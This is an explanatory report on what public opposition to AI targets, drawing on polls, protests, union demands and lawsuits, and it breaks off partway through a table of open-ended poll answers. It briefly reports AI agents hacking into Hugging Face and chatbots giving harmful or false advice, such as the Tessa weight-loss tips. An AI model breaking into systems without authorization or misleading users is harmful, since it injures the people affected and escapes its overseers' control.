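# What Public Opposition to AI Targets: Evidence from Polls, Protests, Union Demands and Lawsuits

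## How objections to AI can be sorted by what they target

Public opposition to artificial intelligence (AI) includes poll respondents who distrust the technology, residents who fight data centers, unions that bargain over AI, and authors who sue the companies that build it. By late 2026 these conflicts had reached national politics in several countries. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) lists temporary halts to data center construction in San Francisco, New York State and Thailand, street protests in India, Britain and France, and college students who boo any mention of AI at graduation. Most of the detailed evidence on what people object to is American.

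It is easier to measure how many people object to AI than to find out what they object to. In October 2026, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), but that figure doesn't show what they want changed. A student whose chatbot invented a citation, an illustrator who has lost commissions and a farmer with a data center being built across the road could all give that answer. A more truthful chatbot would address only the student's objection.

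Luccioni and LaCroix trace part of the confusion to the word "AI", which can mean a computing method, a single model, a product, the buildings and chips behind it, or a future system that nobody has built. They note that protest posters have shown killer robots, surveillance cameras and statistics on chatbots' water use, and conclude that the target of the anger is often unclear. They rely on examples rather than a count, and people who use the vague word can still have a specific grievance. Residents who oppose a data center, for instance, usually know exactly which one they oppose.

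### Six kinds of objection

Objections to AI can be sorted into six kinds. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) collects 43 disputes over AI from around the world, including a clear example of each kind.

- A *model behavior objection* concerns what an AI system outputs or does, such as false statements, harmful advice or unauthorized break-ins. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer, Jake Moffatt, about a fare adjustment, and the airline refused to honor what the bot had promised. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate Moffatt.
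- An *ownership objection* concerns whose work, likeness or data an AI system is built from, and who controls it and profits from it. Authors sued the AI developer Anthropic over its use of pirated books, and in 2025 the company agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion.
- A *deployment objection* concerns where, by whom and on what terms people use AI. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon.
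- A *surveillance objection* concerns the use of AI to watch, identify or track people, however accurately it does so. In 2021 Amnesty International and the Internet Freedom Foundation campaigned for a ban on mass surveillance systems in Hyderabad, India.
- An *infrastructure objection* concerns the data centers behind AI, including their power, water, noise, land use and cost. Residents of Peculiar, Missouri, mobilized against a $1.5 billion project, and in October 2024 the town's aldermen struck data centers from its permitted land uses.
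- A *pace objection* concerns the development of more capable AI at all, or this fast. In 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter went on a 30-day hunger strike to demand that Anthropic pause its work toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work.

These six labels are working terms that don't come from any survey or study. They are useful mainly because each identifies a different party who would have to act, such as an airline to correct a chatbot or a town board to rezone land. One person can hold several of these objections at once.

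### The counterfactual test

Many complaints could fit more than one category. To separate them, it helps to ask whether the objection would remain if the system behaved exactly as its developer intended. If not, the complaint is about model behavior, and a better system would resolve it. If the objection would remain, better behavior would leave the complaint unchanged or make it worse.

Face recognition shows both results. The software compares a face in an image with a store of photographs and returns likely matches. In 2023 police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, arrested a man named Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's. Dillon told them he had been more than 300 miles away, but software had matched the suspect's image to his photo. He has since been cleared, and he joined a lawsuit in June 2026. His was one of more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to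 the technology in recent years, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. His complaint is mainly a model behavior objection, because software that worked as intended would not have returned his photo.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which brought Dillon's lawsuit, has argued that face recognition would be dangerous even if it never made a mistake, because governments could precisely track people as they leave home, attend a protest or travel to the doctor. Greater accuracy strengthens this surveillance objection, since software that loses people half the time threatens them less than software that never does.

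Objections to face recognition's errors and to its use for mass surveillance both still apply. The technology is much less accurate on surveillance images, where subjects do not cooperate, than in everyday uses such as unlocking a phone, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. The same paper treats mass surveillance as raising further problems. People often hold both objections. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a representative American survey from 2020 in which security, accuracy and privacy mattered most to people's views of government face recognition. When San Francisco banned its own agencies from using the technology in 2019, supporters cited errors and racial bias along with the chilling effect on civil liberties.

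Even the wrongful-arrest suits are partly about how police use face recognition, not just about its errors. Dillon's complaint also faults the police for letting software "stand in for an investigation." In a similar case in Florence, Kentucky, a detective arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud after a match, although department policy treats matches only as leads. A federal judge refused in November to dismiss the suit. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that the Constitution forbids arrests that rest on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI." Such a rule would limit how police use a match even when the software identifies the right person.

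The objection that AI will eliminate jobs is mainly an objection to deployment, because a system that does the work well threatens more jobs than one that does it badly. In the October poll, 65% of Americans saw a high risk that AI will eliminate many jobs. People often combine this objection with complaints about quality. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, replaced its human helpline with a chatbot called Tessa, which then gave users weight-loss tips. The charity withdrew Tessa within weeks. Better advice from the chatbot would have resolved the users' complaint without bringing back the people who used to answer the phone.

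In 2025, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School examined whether the public's objections to AI would persist if the technology improved. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes how 2,357 American adults rated occupations from a list of 940, once with today's AI in mind and once while imagining AI that outperforms people at lower cost. The share of occupations that the public would let AI take over rose from 30% in the first case to 58% in the second. For clergy, childcare workers and therapists, opposition persisted however good the imagined system was. Friis and Riley call resistance that fades as AI improves performance-based and resistance that persists principle-based.

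Their result supports the idea that much reluctance would fade as systems improve, but it does not show that fear of job loss would fade too. Each person gave about ten of the 23,570 ratings reported in the abstract, which is reprinted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), so people were mostly judging other people's jobs. Cashiers are among the occupations where acceptance of AI already exceeds what the technology can do, but cashiers themselves may be less accepting.

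*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of attitudes to military AI, measures principled opposition to autonomous weapons by asking, for example, whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions without human control. It distinguishes this from opposition that depends on civilian harm or battlefield effectiveness. According to the study, a survey can measure such conditional opposition only if it changes the expected performance or consequences from one question to the next.

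The test cannot classify some objections. In the October poll, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of "AI hacking secure computer systems." The question, as reported, does not specify who is at fault. Some respondents may picture a criminal directing an AI tool, while others may picture an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) breaking in without orders. A real event can also be interpreted both ways. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had developed hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Most people would classify that as model behavior. Luccioni and LaCroix object that talk of "rogue" agents presents a company's security failure as a software quirk, when existing rules on corporate responsibility and product safety could deal with it.

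The test is also hard to apply to pace objections, because many of them concern systems that do not exist yet. If developers could prove that future AI would behave as they intend, someone who fears that it will escape human control might drop the objection, but someone who thinks that no company should hold so much power would not.

### What a model-level fix is

A model-level fix is a change to an AI model or to its immediate safeguards. Alignment training, for instance, adjusts a model so its behavior better matches what its developers want. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block certain inputs or outputs. Changes in law, contracts, ownership or use are not model-level fixes.

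The distinction is clearest in how companies have responded to complaints. Air Canada updated its chatbot after the tribunal's decision, which is a model-level fix. After families sued over harm to teenagers, Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. This changed who could use the product and for what. Anthropic promised to destroy its pirated datasets, which changes what the company holds but not how its models answer questions.

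Luccioni and LaCroix are suspicious of technical remedies in general. They describe a habit of addressing social conflicts through their most visible symptoms and treating disputes over data, resources and power as engineering problems that better alignment can solve. Their warning is persuasive for objections that would survive the counterfactual test, but much less so for Moffatt's complaint, which accurate software would have prevented.

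### What people contested in 43 disputes

Pi and colleagues offer the broadest look at what people in open conflict over AI demand. They studied what they call contestation, meaning explicit demands that affected people, workers, campaigners or sometimes regulators make of an identifiable company or authority. This excludes quietly gaming an algorithm, manifestos, scholarly critiques and general online discussion.

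To find cases, the researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported incidents, for words such as "protest," "petition," "lawsuit" and "strike," which returned 296 results. They also drew on press reports and two academic studies of 40 and 48 cases. Removing duplicates left 87 candidates, and screening reduced these to 43. They stopped collecting at saturation, when new cases added nothing to their categories. One researcher coded every case and built a timeline for it, and two others each coded half as a check. The coders disagreed on 12 cases, mostly because the second had found sources the first had missed, and the three settled these disagreements by discussion.

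They found five things that people contest:

- the system's outputs or decisions, such as a chatbot's false answer
- its design, as when the Dutch tax authority's childcare benefits algorithm treated dual nationality as a risk factor
- the context of its application, where challengers hold that a use is wrong "regardless of technical performance"
- institutional practice, meaning how organizations develop, buy and oversee AI, including secrecy and weak human oversight
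- infrastructure and its effects on the environment

The application-context category comes close to the counterfactual test, but ownership and pace have no categories of their own. Pi and colleagues gave the same two codes, institutional practice and system design, to the writers' suit against Anthropic, to Reichstadter's hunger strike and to a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Sorting by remedy has to separate the suit from the other two, because the writers wanted damages and the destruction of datasets, while Reichstadter and the letter's signers wanted development to stop for a time.

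Only five of the 43 disputes carry a single code. The researchers found that a challenge typically starts with a concrete harm and then widens to the design and the organization behind it. In Arkansas in 2016, for example, a scoring tool sharply cut home care hours for nearly half of the state's beneficiaries of Medicaid, the public health program for people on low incomes. Evidence in the resulting lawsuits showed that the algorithm failed to account for some medical conditions. A federal court then found that the state had violated due process, the right to fair procedure. The state replaced the tool in 2019, and a 2023 settlement required it to pay damages and explain future cuts in detail.

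Online complaints can widen in a similar way. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people talk about "AI slop," or low-quality generated content, found posters blaming the people who make and circulate it. Some posters left platforms or canceled subscriptions.

Companies and authorities usually pushed back, in six ways. They denied responsibility, denied or played down the harm, restricted who could challenge them and where, defended the algorithm as the right choice, kept information secret, or made small concessions and delayed the rest. Several of these responses change the apparent target of the complaint, and the two sides often dispute whether the model or the institution is at fault. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which would have made the dispute about the chatbot's conduct rather than the airline's.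 After a false match led Detroit officers to arrest a woman who was eight months pregnant, the city's police chief blamed "poor investigative work" rather than the software.

Secrecy had a similar effect in Idaho, where plaintiffs in 2012 challenged the formula that set their Medicaid budgets. When the state called the formula a trade secret, the plaintiffs shifted their argument from its logic to due process, since the state had given them no real chance to contest the cuts. In 2017 they won a settlement that required the state to build a new tool. The state was slow to do so, and in March 2025 a court held the department that runs Medicaid in contempt.

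Five factors shaped the outcomes: how tangible the harm was and how clearly it could be traced to someone; whether challengers built coalitions and drew publicity; how much the institution would lose by giving way, and whether it had an alternative; whether anyone could enforce a decision; and how challengers framed the problem. Disputes ended fastest when the harm was immediate and a replacement was available. In 2020 an algorithm lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades, the school-leaving results that British universities use for admission, and the government returned to teachers' assessments within days of the protests. Other outcomes differed because of enforcement. Anthropic settled with the authors under American copyright law, while Clearview AI, an American face recognition company, largely avoided paying European privacy fines by arguing that it falls outside European jurisdiction.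 The open letter calling for a pause drew thousands of signatures, but no pause followed. The researchers attribute this to harms that had not yet happened and a demand that conflicted with the industry's commercial direction.

Outcomes also came at different levels and in no fixed order. Some people got money or restored benefits while the system stayed in place. Character.AI restricted minors' access before any of the individual lawsuits had ended. The researchers drew the five factors from only 43 cases and did not test them on new disputes. The factors therefore describe what tended to occur together, and with so few cases, several explanations can fit the same result.

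The collection also cannot show how common each target is. The researchers coded 30 of the 43 disputes as objections to institutional practice, 24 to design, 15 to outputs, 13 to application context and one to infrastructure. But they chose cases for variety and stopped when new ones taught them nothing new, so more zoning fights over data centers would have added little, however many there were. They also relied on public sources, which favor disputes that reached a court or a newspaper.

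### What each kind of evidence can pick up

Estimating what share of the public holds a view requires a representative sample, which is a group chosen to resemble the whole population. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,330 adult citizens. The center found that 42% expected AI to have negative effects on the country over the next decade, while 17% expected positive effects.

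Another sample would have given slightly different numbers, and the margin of error measures how different. For a simple random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives some answer, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.42 and *n* = 1,330, the margin is about 2.7 percentage points, so the true share probably lies between 39% and 45%. Pollsters usually weight their samples to match the population, which widens the margin somewhat. Subgroups also have wider margins, nearly six points for a group of 300. The formula covers only chance variation between samples, not errors caused by a leading question or a missing answer option. It does not strictly apply to quota samples like the one Friis and Riley used, which matched census demographics but was not randomly selected.

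Polls reach people who would never march or sue. Most use closed questions, which respondents answer from a fixed list, so they miss objections the pollster did not think of. Open questions, which people answer in their own words, avoid that problem but tend to favor whatever is already on people's minds.

Outside polling, objections to AI become visible where an institution can receive them. Residents can fight a data center before a zoning board, but no comparable body holds hearings on how fast AI should advance. Banners at marches show the message organizers chose, which may not be why everyone came. Unions bargain over what a contract can govern, such as staffing and consent, so their demands tend to concern deployment and ownership. A lawsuit needs a plaintiff with an injury that a law covers. Novelists can sue under copyright law, but someone who simply thinks AI is moving too fast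 usually has no claim to file. A count of lawsuits will therefore overrepresent objections about ownership and underrepresent objections about pace, whatever the public thinks.

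## What national polls say people fear

Americans have become warier of AI since 2021, and most of the change came within a few months. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, regularly asks how people feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who are more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026 (McClain and Park, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). The share who are more excited than concerned halved to 9%, and most of the rest were equally concerned and excited.

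Pew Research Center (2026) reports that the share of adults mainly concerned about AI rose from 38% in December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 52% in August 2023. It has stayed within two points of 52% since. The 2021 question opened by describing AI as computer programs that learn human tasks. Pew had dropped that description by December 2022, when the figure had moved only one point since 2021, so the new wording explains little of the rise. The latest survey covered 3,488 adults and has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the small movements since 2023 may be chance.

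Other pollsters have recorded a sharper turn since 2025. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey conducted with Bentley University, 39% said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier and close to the 40% recorded in 2023. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a phone survey of 1,397 adults in March, found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025.

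These headline figures vary widely, partly because some pollsters offer a middle answer. Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a second round of its spring survey, conducted with 1,320 adults in June and July. In that round, 39% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, 18% a positive one and 35% an equal mix. These results had not changed significantly since spring. In the ABC News poll, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, with almost nobody in between.

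The simple formula gives a margin of error of 2.7 points for a sample the size of Annenberg's, but the center reports 3.5 because it weights its data. It puts the "design effect" of its weights at 1.67, and multiplying 2.7 by the square root of 1.67 gives 3.5.

### The October 2026 poll

ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos published their poll on October 21, 2026, after a series of public warnings from technology leaders. In the poll, 17% of people called AI extremely bad for society, while 2% called it extremely good. People were evenly split on AI's effect on them personally, with 50% calling it good and 49% bad.

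ABC News also reports how many people saw a "high risk" of five possible consequences of AI's growth.

- *Hacking of secure computer systems (73%).* Majorities of every party and age group gave this answer. The break-ins by AI agents that summer may have raised the figure, although the wording covers human criminals too.
- *The elimination of many jobs (65%).* Majorities agreed across age, party and income. This is mainly a deployment objection.
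- *People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62%).* This was more common among adults under 50 (67%). Better systems invite more reliance, so the worry survives the counterfactual test. A developer could train a model to make users think for themselves, but that would change what the developer intends.
- *Greater economic inequality (54%).* This concerns who gains from AI, which makes it mainly an ownership objection.
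- *Human extinction (33%).* The item leaves open how extinction would happen. Someone who pictures AI escaping control has a model behavior objection, and someone who pictures a person using AI to build a weapon does not.

Fewer people expected benefits. Only 34% saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, about the same as the share who saw a high risk of extinction.

People can judge something to be a high risk without wanting any particular change. A security engineer might rate the risk of hacking as high and still be enthusiastic about AI.

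### Jobs, power and who gains

Pollsters ask about job loss more often than about any other specific fear, and the share of people who expect it has risen in several polls. In Quinnipiac's poll, 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. Pew, which asks about the next 20 years, found 71%, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup, which asks about the next ten, found 79%, up from 73% in 2025. YouGov (2026) found 63% in February, about the same as the previous September.

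People worry less about their own jobs. In a Quinnipiac poll, 30% of employed adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. Many of those who expect job losses are therefore thinking of other people or the economy as a whole.

Many Americans also think AI companies want this outcome. CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked 2,064 adults in May whether companies and developers are trying to encourage AI's use for each of four purposes. The share who said yes was 78% both for replacing human workers and for giving themselves more power. But 71% said yes for scientific and medical advances, and 68% for making tasks easier. Respondents could say yes to all four, so the answers don't show which motive they think matters most. The belief still matters for the counterfactual test, because someone who thinks a company builds AI to replace workers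 fears a system that works exactly as the company intended.

Two-thirds of the same sample doubted that government policy would ensure AI is used appropriately. Those doubters were especially likely to expect job losses, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). Only 27% told Gallup they trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly.

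Questions about who benefits from AI get similar answers. In a May 9–11 poll, YouGov (2026) found that 64% of respondents thought AI was unlikely to create economic gains that benefit everyone. Of that group, 69% were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects. Among respondents who thought such gains were likely, 55% were optimistic. Doubts about shared gains may make people pessimistic about AI, but a general dislike of AI might also lower their economic expectations. Quinnipiac asked whether the people and organizations leading AI development represent respondents' interests. Only 5% said yes, 47% said no, and 46% said they didn't know enough to answer.

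### Privacy and surveillance

When polls ask about both privacy and jobs, more people often expect AI to harm privacy. Annenberg asked about 13 areas of life over its two rounds, and people were most negative about personal privacy and data security, where 69% expected a negative effect over the next ten years and 6% a positive one. Jobs came third, at 58%, behind children's safety online. In a Fox News survey of 1,001 registered voters in April, 63% thought AI hurts people's privacy and 56% thought it hurts job creation (Balara, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, 2026).

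Answers about privacy are hard to classify, though. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, 71% expected the increased use of AI to make their personal information less secure. They may have been thinking of a chatbot that leaks what users tell it, which better software would help prevent, or of a company that gathers personal data on purpose, in which case the problem is software that works as designed.

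Few of these pollsters ask about surveillance separately. Quinnipiac asked about the military's use of AI in surveillance for security purposes, and 45% were in favor and 44% against. In March, YouGov found that 76% were concerned about technology's effect on government surveillance, but that question covered all technology, not just AI.

### Errors, rogue systems and extinction

In Quinnipiac's poll, 76% of respondents said they can trust AI-generated information "only some of the time" or "hardly ever." This distrust concerns model behavior and would fade if AI became reliable. It also doesn't rule out regular use, since 51% had used AI to research topics they were curious about.

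The level of distrust depends on the task. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens in late March and early April how much they trust AI to do four things. For giving accurate information, 47% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount, while 45% trusted it not much or not at all. The share with little or no trust rose to 56% for making unbiased decisions and 64% for making ethical ones. Some of the doubt about ethical decisions might remain however much AI improves, because some people may believe a machine should not make such decisions at all.

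In the largest survey, the fewest people were concerned about AI "going rogue," a fear about how the model itself behaves. Anthropic paid for the survey, and YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents selected which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated their worry on a five-point scale (Anthropic, 2026). Job loss led with 64%, followed by "cognitive dependency," or losing the ability to think for oneself, with 56%, and misinformation with 52%. People cited criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue," according to Anthropic's summary. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports that the rogue scenario came last, at 27%.

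Anthropic has a stake in these results because it sells AI and publishes proposals for regulating it. It did report findings that are unflattering to the industry. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on the list. But Anthropic also chose the 20 harms and counted anyone at least "somewhat worried" as worried. The large sample reduces the margin of error to 0.6 points, though it doesn't correct for those choices or for differences between people who join online panels and people who don't.

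Fears about how AI models behave can rank first or last, depending on the survey. An AI that hacks secure systems tops the October 2026 list, though this counts as model behavior only if respondents meant an AI acting on its own. An AI that goes rogue is at the bottom of Anthropic's list. The break-ins of summer 2026 happened between the two surveys. The questions also differed. Hacking is a familiar crime that doesn't require a rogue AI, and rating a risk as high is easier than admitting to personal worry.

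Answers about extinction also depend on how the question is asked. In a poll from May 29 to June 1, YouGov (2026) tested a statement adapted from AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that all of humanity would die if anyone created a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. The statement is much stronger than the October item because it treats extinction as certain once someone builds such a system, so a person could reject it and still think the risk is high.

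Of the national polls, Quinnipiac's came closest to running the counterfactual test. It asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% wanted to rely on both AI and a human, 3% wanted AI alone, and 14% rejected the tool in favor of a human alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took this as a sign of distrust. But a careful patient might also want both, because a human may catch mistakes that a more accurate tool makes.

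Gallup polls provide some evidence that Americans can come to see AI as more capable without thinking better of its effects. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who think AI does worse than people fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Over the same period, the share who think AI does more harm than good hardly changed, and the share who expect job losses rose.

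### The pace of development

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, and almost nobody thinks it is moving too slowly. The share who said "too fast" was 63% in a Pew poll in February, 71% in a YouGov poll of May 9–11, and 65% in another YouGov poll three weeks later. The drop between the two YouGov polls may not reflect a real change in opinion, because the later poll probably let people answer that they were unsure. Its reported answers leave about 12% of people unaccounted for, while those in the earlier poll add up to 100%.

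People can agree that AI is moving too fast without wanting developers to stop. Anthropic asked people to choose up to three steps that would best ensure AI benefits humanity. Only 27% chose slowing development for safety, compared with 47% for legal liability for companies that cause harm and 44% for putting safety before growth. Some people may say "too fast" because they expect rogue systems, and others because they need time to retrain for another job.

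### Sorting the answers

The table below applies the counterfactual test to the main items in these polls. The percentages come from different questions, so they do not form a single ranking.

| What people answered | Share | Pollster or report | Would the objection remain if AI behaved as intended? | Kind of objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 65–79% | CBS News, Quinnipiac University, McClain and Park, Gallup | Yes | Deployment |
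| High risk that AI eliminates many jobs | 65% | ABC News | Yes | Deployment |
| Companies promote AI to replace workers | 78% | CBS News | Yes | Deployment |
| Unwilling to have an AI program as direct supervisor | 80% | Quinnipiac University | Probably | Deployment |
| High risk that people can't decide without AI | 62% | ABC News | Yes | Deployment |
| Worried about cognitive dependency | 56% | Anthropic | Yes | Deployment |
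| Against the military using AI to select targets | 51% | Quinnipiac University | For some people | Deployment or model behavior |
| Companies promote AI to gain power | 78% | CBS News | Yes | Ownership |
| Economic gains for everyone are unlikely | 64% | YouGov | Yes | Ownership |
| High risk of greater inequality | 54% | ABC News | Yes | Ownership |
| AI's leaders do not represent my interests | 47% | Quinnipiac University | Yes | Ownership |
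| Against military use of AI for surveillance | 44% | Quinnipiac University | Yes | Surveillance |
| Negative effect on the environment | 48% | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Yes | Infrastructure |
| Negative effect on household utility costs | 38% | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Yes | Infrastructure |
| AI is advancing too fast | 63–71% | Pew Research Center, YouGov, YouGov | Depends on the reason | Pace |
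| High risk of AI hacking secure systems | 73% | ABC News | Depends on who directs the AI | Model behavior or deployment |
| Negative effect on privacy and data security | 69% | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Depends: leaks or deliberate collection | Model behavior, ownership or surveillance |
| Negative effect on children's safety online | 61% | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Depends: harmful chatbots or human predators | Model behavior or deployment |
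| Worried about misinformation | 52% | Anthropic | Depends: errors or deliberate fakes | Model behavior or deployment |
| High risk of human extinction | 33% | ABC News | Depends: loss of control or misuse | Model behavior, deployment or pace |
| AI's information is seldom trustworthy | 76% | Quinnipiac University | No | Model behavior |
| Little or no trust in AI to be unbiased | 56% | YouGov | Mostly not | Model behavior |
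| Worried about AI going rogue | 27% | The Decoder | No | Model behavior |

Large majorities expect job losses from AI, doubt that everyone will benefit and think that companies are seeking power. None of these views depends on AI making mistakes. But large majorities also distrust what AI tells them. These percentages are better evidence of public concern than the number of rows in the table. More than half the rows describe objections that would remain even if AI behaved better, but that doesn't show that most public concern is of this kind, because the count depends on what pollsters chose to ask.

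The table leaves out general questions, such as whether AI is bad for society, because any of the six kinds of objection could be the reason for a person's answer.

### Age, party and use

In Pew's polls, the share of adults under 30 who are mainly concerned about AI rose from 39% to 55% in two years. Over the same period, the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 56% to 47%, so the national figure has barely moved since 2024. Gallup also found the largest recent shift among young adults, 47% of whom now think AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024.

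Polls conflict on whether young adults are more pessimistic about jobs than older adults. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% of adults born from 1997 on expected fewer job opportunities, the highest share of any generation. When CBS News and YouGov asked a similar question two months later, the figure for adults under 30 was 57%, the lowest of any age group. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the 24-point gap.

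One possible reason is how the pollsters find people. Quinnipiac dials random phone numbers, Fox News draws names at random from a national voter file, and Annenberg uses a randomly recruited panel. All three found young adults especially negative. YouGov uses a panel that people sign up for, and young people who volunteer for paid online surveys may be more at ease with technology than others their age. CBS News lists selection bias in panel participation among the errors its margin of error does not cover. The random samples deserve more weight on this point. YouGov's results are also mixed. In its May 9–11 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families rely on.

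Party differences are smallest on jobs and largest on money and government. Job loss was the top fear of both parties in Anthropic's survey, at 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans. The October 2026 poll found a 30-point gap on inequality, which 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw as a high risk. The gap on extinction was 16 points (40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans). Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans think it is important for the country to be the AI leader, compared with 34% of Democrats. Even so, about two-thirds of Republicans told YouGov in May that AI is moving too fast.

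Trust in the government to regulate AI seems to depend on who is in power. Pew found that in 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under President Trump, the figures were 61% for Republicans and 74% for Democrats. Some of this distrust is therefore directed at a particular administration and could reverse after an election.

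People who use AI often are more positive than non-users about its overall effect on the country, but about as likely to expect it to harm privacy and jobs. In Annenberg's summer round, 29% of heavy users, who had used AI many times or almost daily in the past month, expected a positive effect on the country and 29% a negative one. Among people who had not used it in that month, 9% expected a positive effect and 54% a negative one. But 69% of heavy users and 68% of non-users expected harm to privacy, and 57% and 58%, respectively, expected harm to jobs. Heavy users were less likely to expect a negative effect on education, at 31% compared with 49% of non-users. A survey like this can't show whether using AI improves people's opinion of it or whether people with a good opinion use it more.

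Anthropic did find a difference on jobs: 54% of people who use AI daily at work worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who do not use it at all. Annenberg asked people for a forecast, while Anthropic asked about personal worry, and someone who uses AI all day may expect job losses without feeling threatened. The heaviest users in Anthropic's survey, who use AI daily both at work and at home, supported a government role in AI about as often as everyone else (74% compared with 71%).

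Familiarity with AI doesn't remove distrust of the industry. In Quinnipiac's poll, 64% of respondents who felt they knew a great deal about AI thought the people leading its development do not represent their interests. The share was 29% among those who felt they knew hardly anything, mainly because most of them didn't feel able to judge.

### Other countries

People in most countries are less worried than Americans. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries surveyed that spring. A median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited, as IT-Online reports. Pew's American figures that June were 50%, 38% and 10%. About half of adults in Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were also mainly concerned. People who were mainly excited were not the largest group in any of the 25 countries.

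Some people may be calm about AI because they have heard too little about it to form an objection. Pew Research Center (2025) found that a median of 34% had heard or read a lot about AI, while 47% had heard a little and 14% nothing. Opinions may harden as use spreads.

Worry about AI looks more prominent when people are asked to name their top concerns. Public First, a British research firm, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Britain, France, Germany, Poland and Japan. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose immigration, energy security or geopolitical rivalries, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. The choices also included inflation and war, so the result shows that AI is a major public issue in many countries.

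These results compare how much people worry, so they can't show whether Greeks fear surveillance more than Australians do. Research on specific uses gives some indication of what people fear. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a review of 251 studies from many countries, found that people tend to be more supportive where they see AI as helping humans, as in medical diagnosis, and more skeptical where it seems to replace human judgment or threaten civil liberties. Trust in institutions also matters. Confidence in a diagnostic tool, for example, may come partly from confidence in the health system that uses it. But 28% of those studies cover the United States, compared with just under 10% each for Germany and Britain, and only about one in ten compares several countries.

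### What a fixed list leaves out

Closed questions track change well. Pew could show that concern jumped in early 2023 because it had asked nearly the same question before. A list of answers also reminds people of harms they might not have thought of, so closed questions measure how many people would agree with a complaint once someone raises it.

But respondents can rank only what the pollster lists. Job loss is second in the October 2026 poll, third among Annenberg's 13 areas and first among Anthropic's 20 harms. Hacking leads the October list, which omits privacy. If the pollsters had included an item on personal data, the top fear might have been different even if everyone's opinions were the same. Research can omit entire subjects in the same way. Artificial general intelligence was almost absent from the empirical research covered by the review of 251 studies, which surprised the reviewers.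 That research therefore offers little evidence about the systems at issue in many objections to the pace of AI development.

The largest gap in the polls is on ownership. Several pollsters ask about control and profit, through questions on companies' motives, inequality or whose interests AI's leaders represent. Far fewer ask about the material used to build AI. Annenberg's item on the creative arts, where 43% expected a negative effect, comes close, but people could choose that answer simply because they find AI songs dull. Pew asks about the security of personal information, not whether companies should have used it for training. None of the five risks in the October poll covers the use of people's work for training without their permission.

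## What people say in their own words, and how question wording changes answers

Open questions can show whether people object, unprompted, to the use of their work to train AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025) describes one such question from June 2025. The center asked 5,023 adults to rate the risks of AI for society, and 57% called them high or very high. It then asked 1,515 of that group to give their main reason in their own words.

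Coders sorted the answers into categories, and one answer could fall into several. The shares below come from Pew Research Center's full results, *American Trends Panel W173* (2025). The last column shows the results of the counterfactual test.

| Main reason for rating the risks high | Share | What it includes | Would the objection remain if AI behaved as intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
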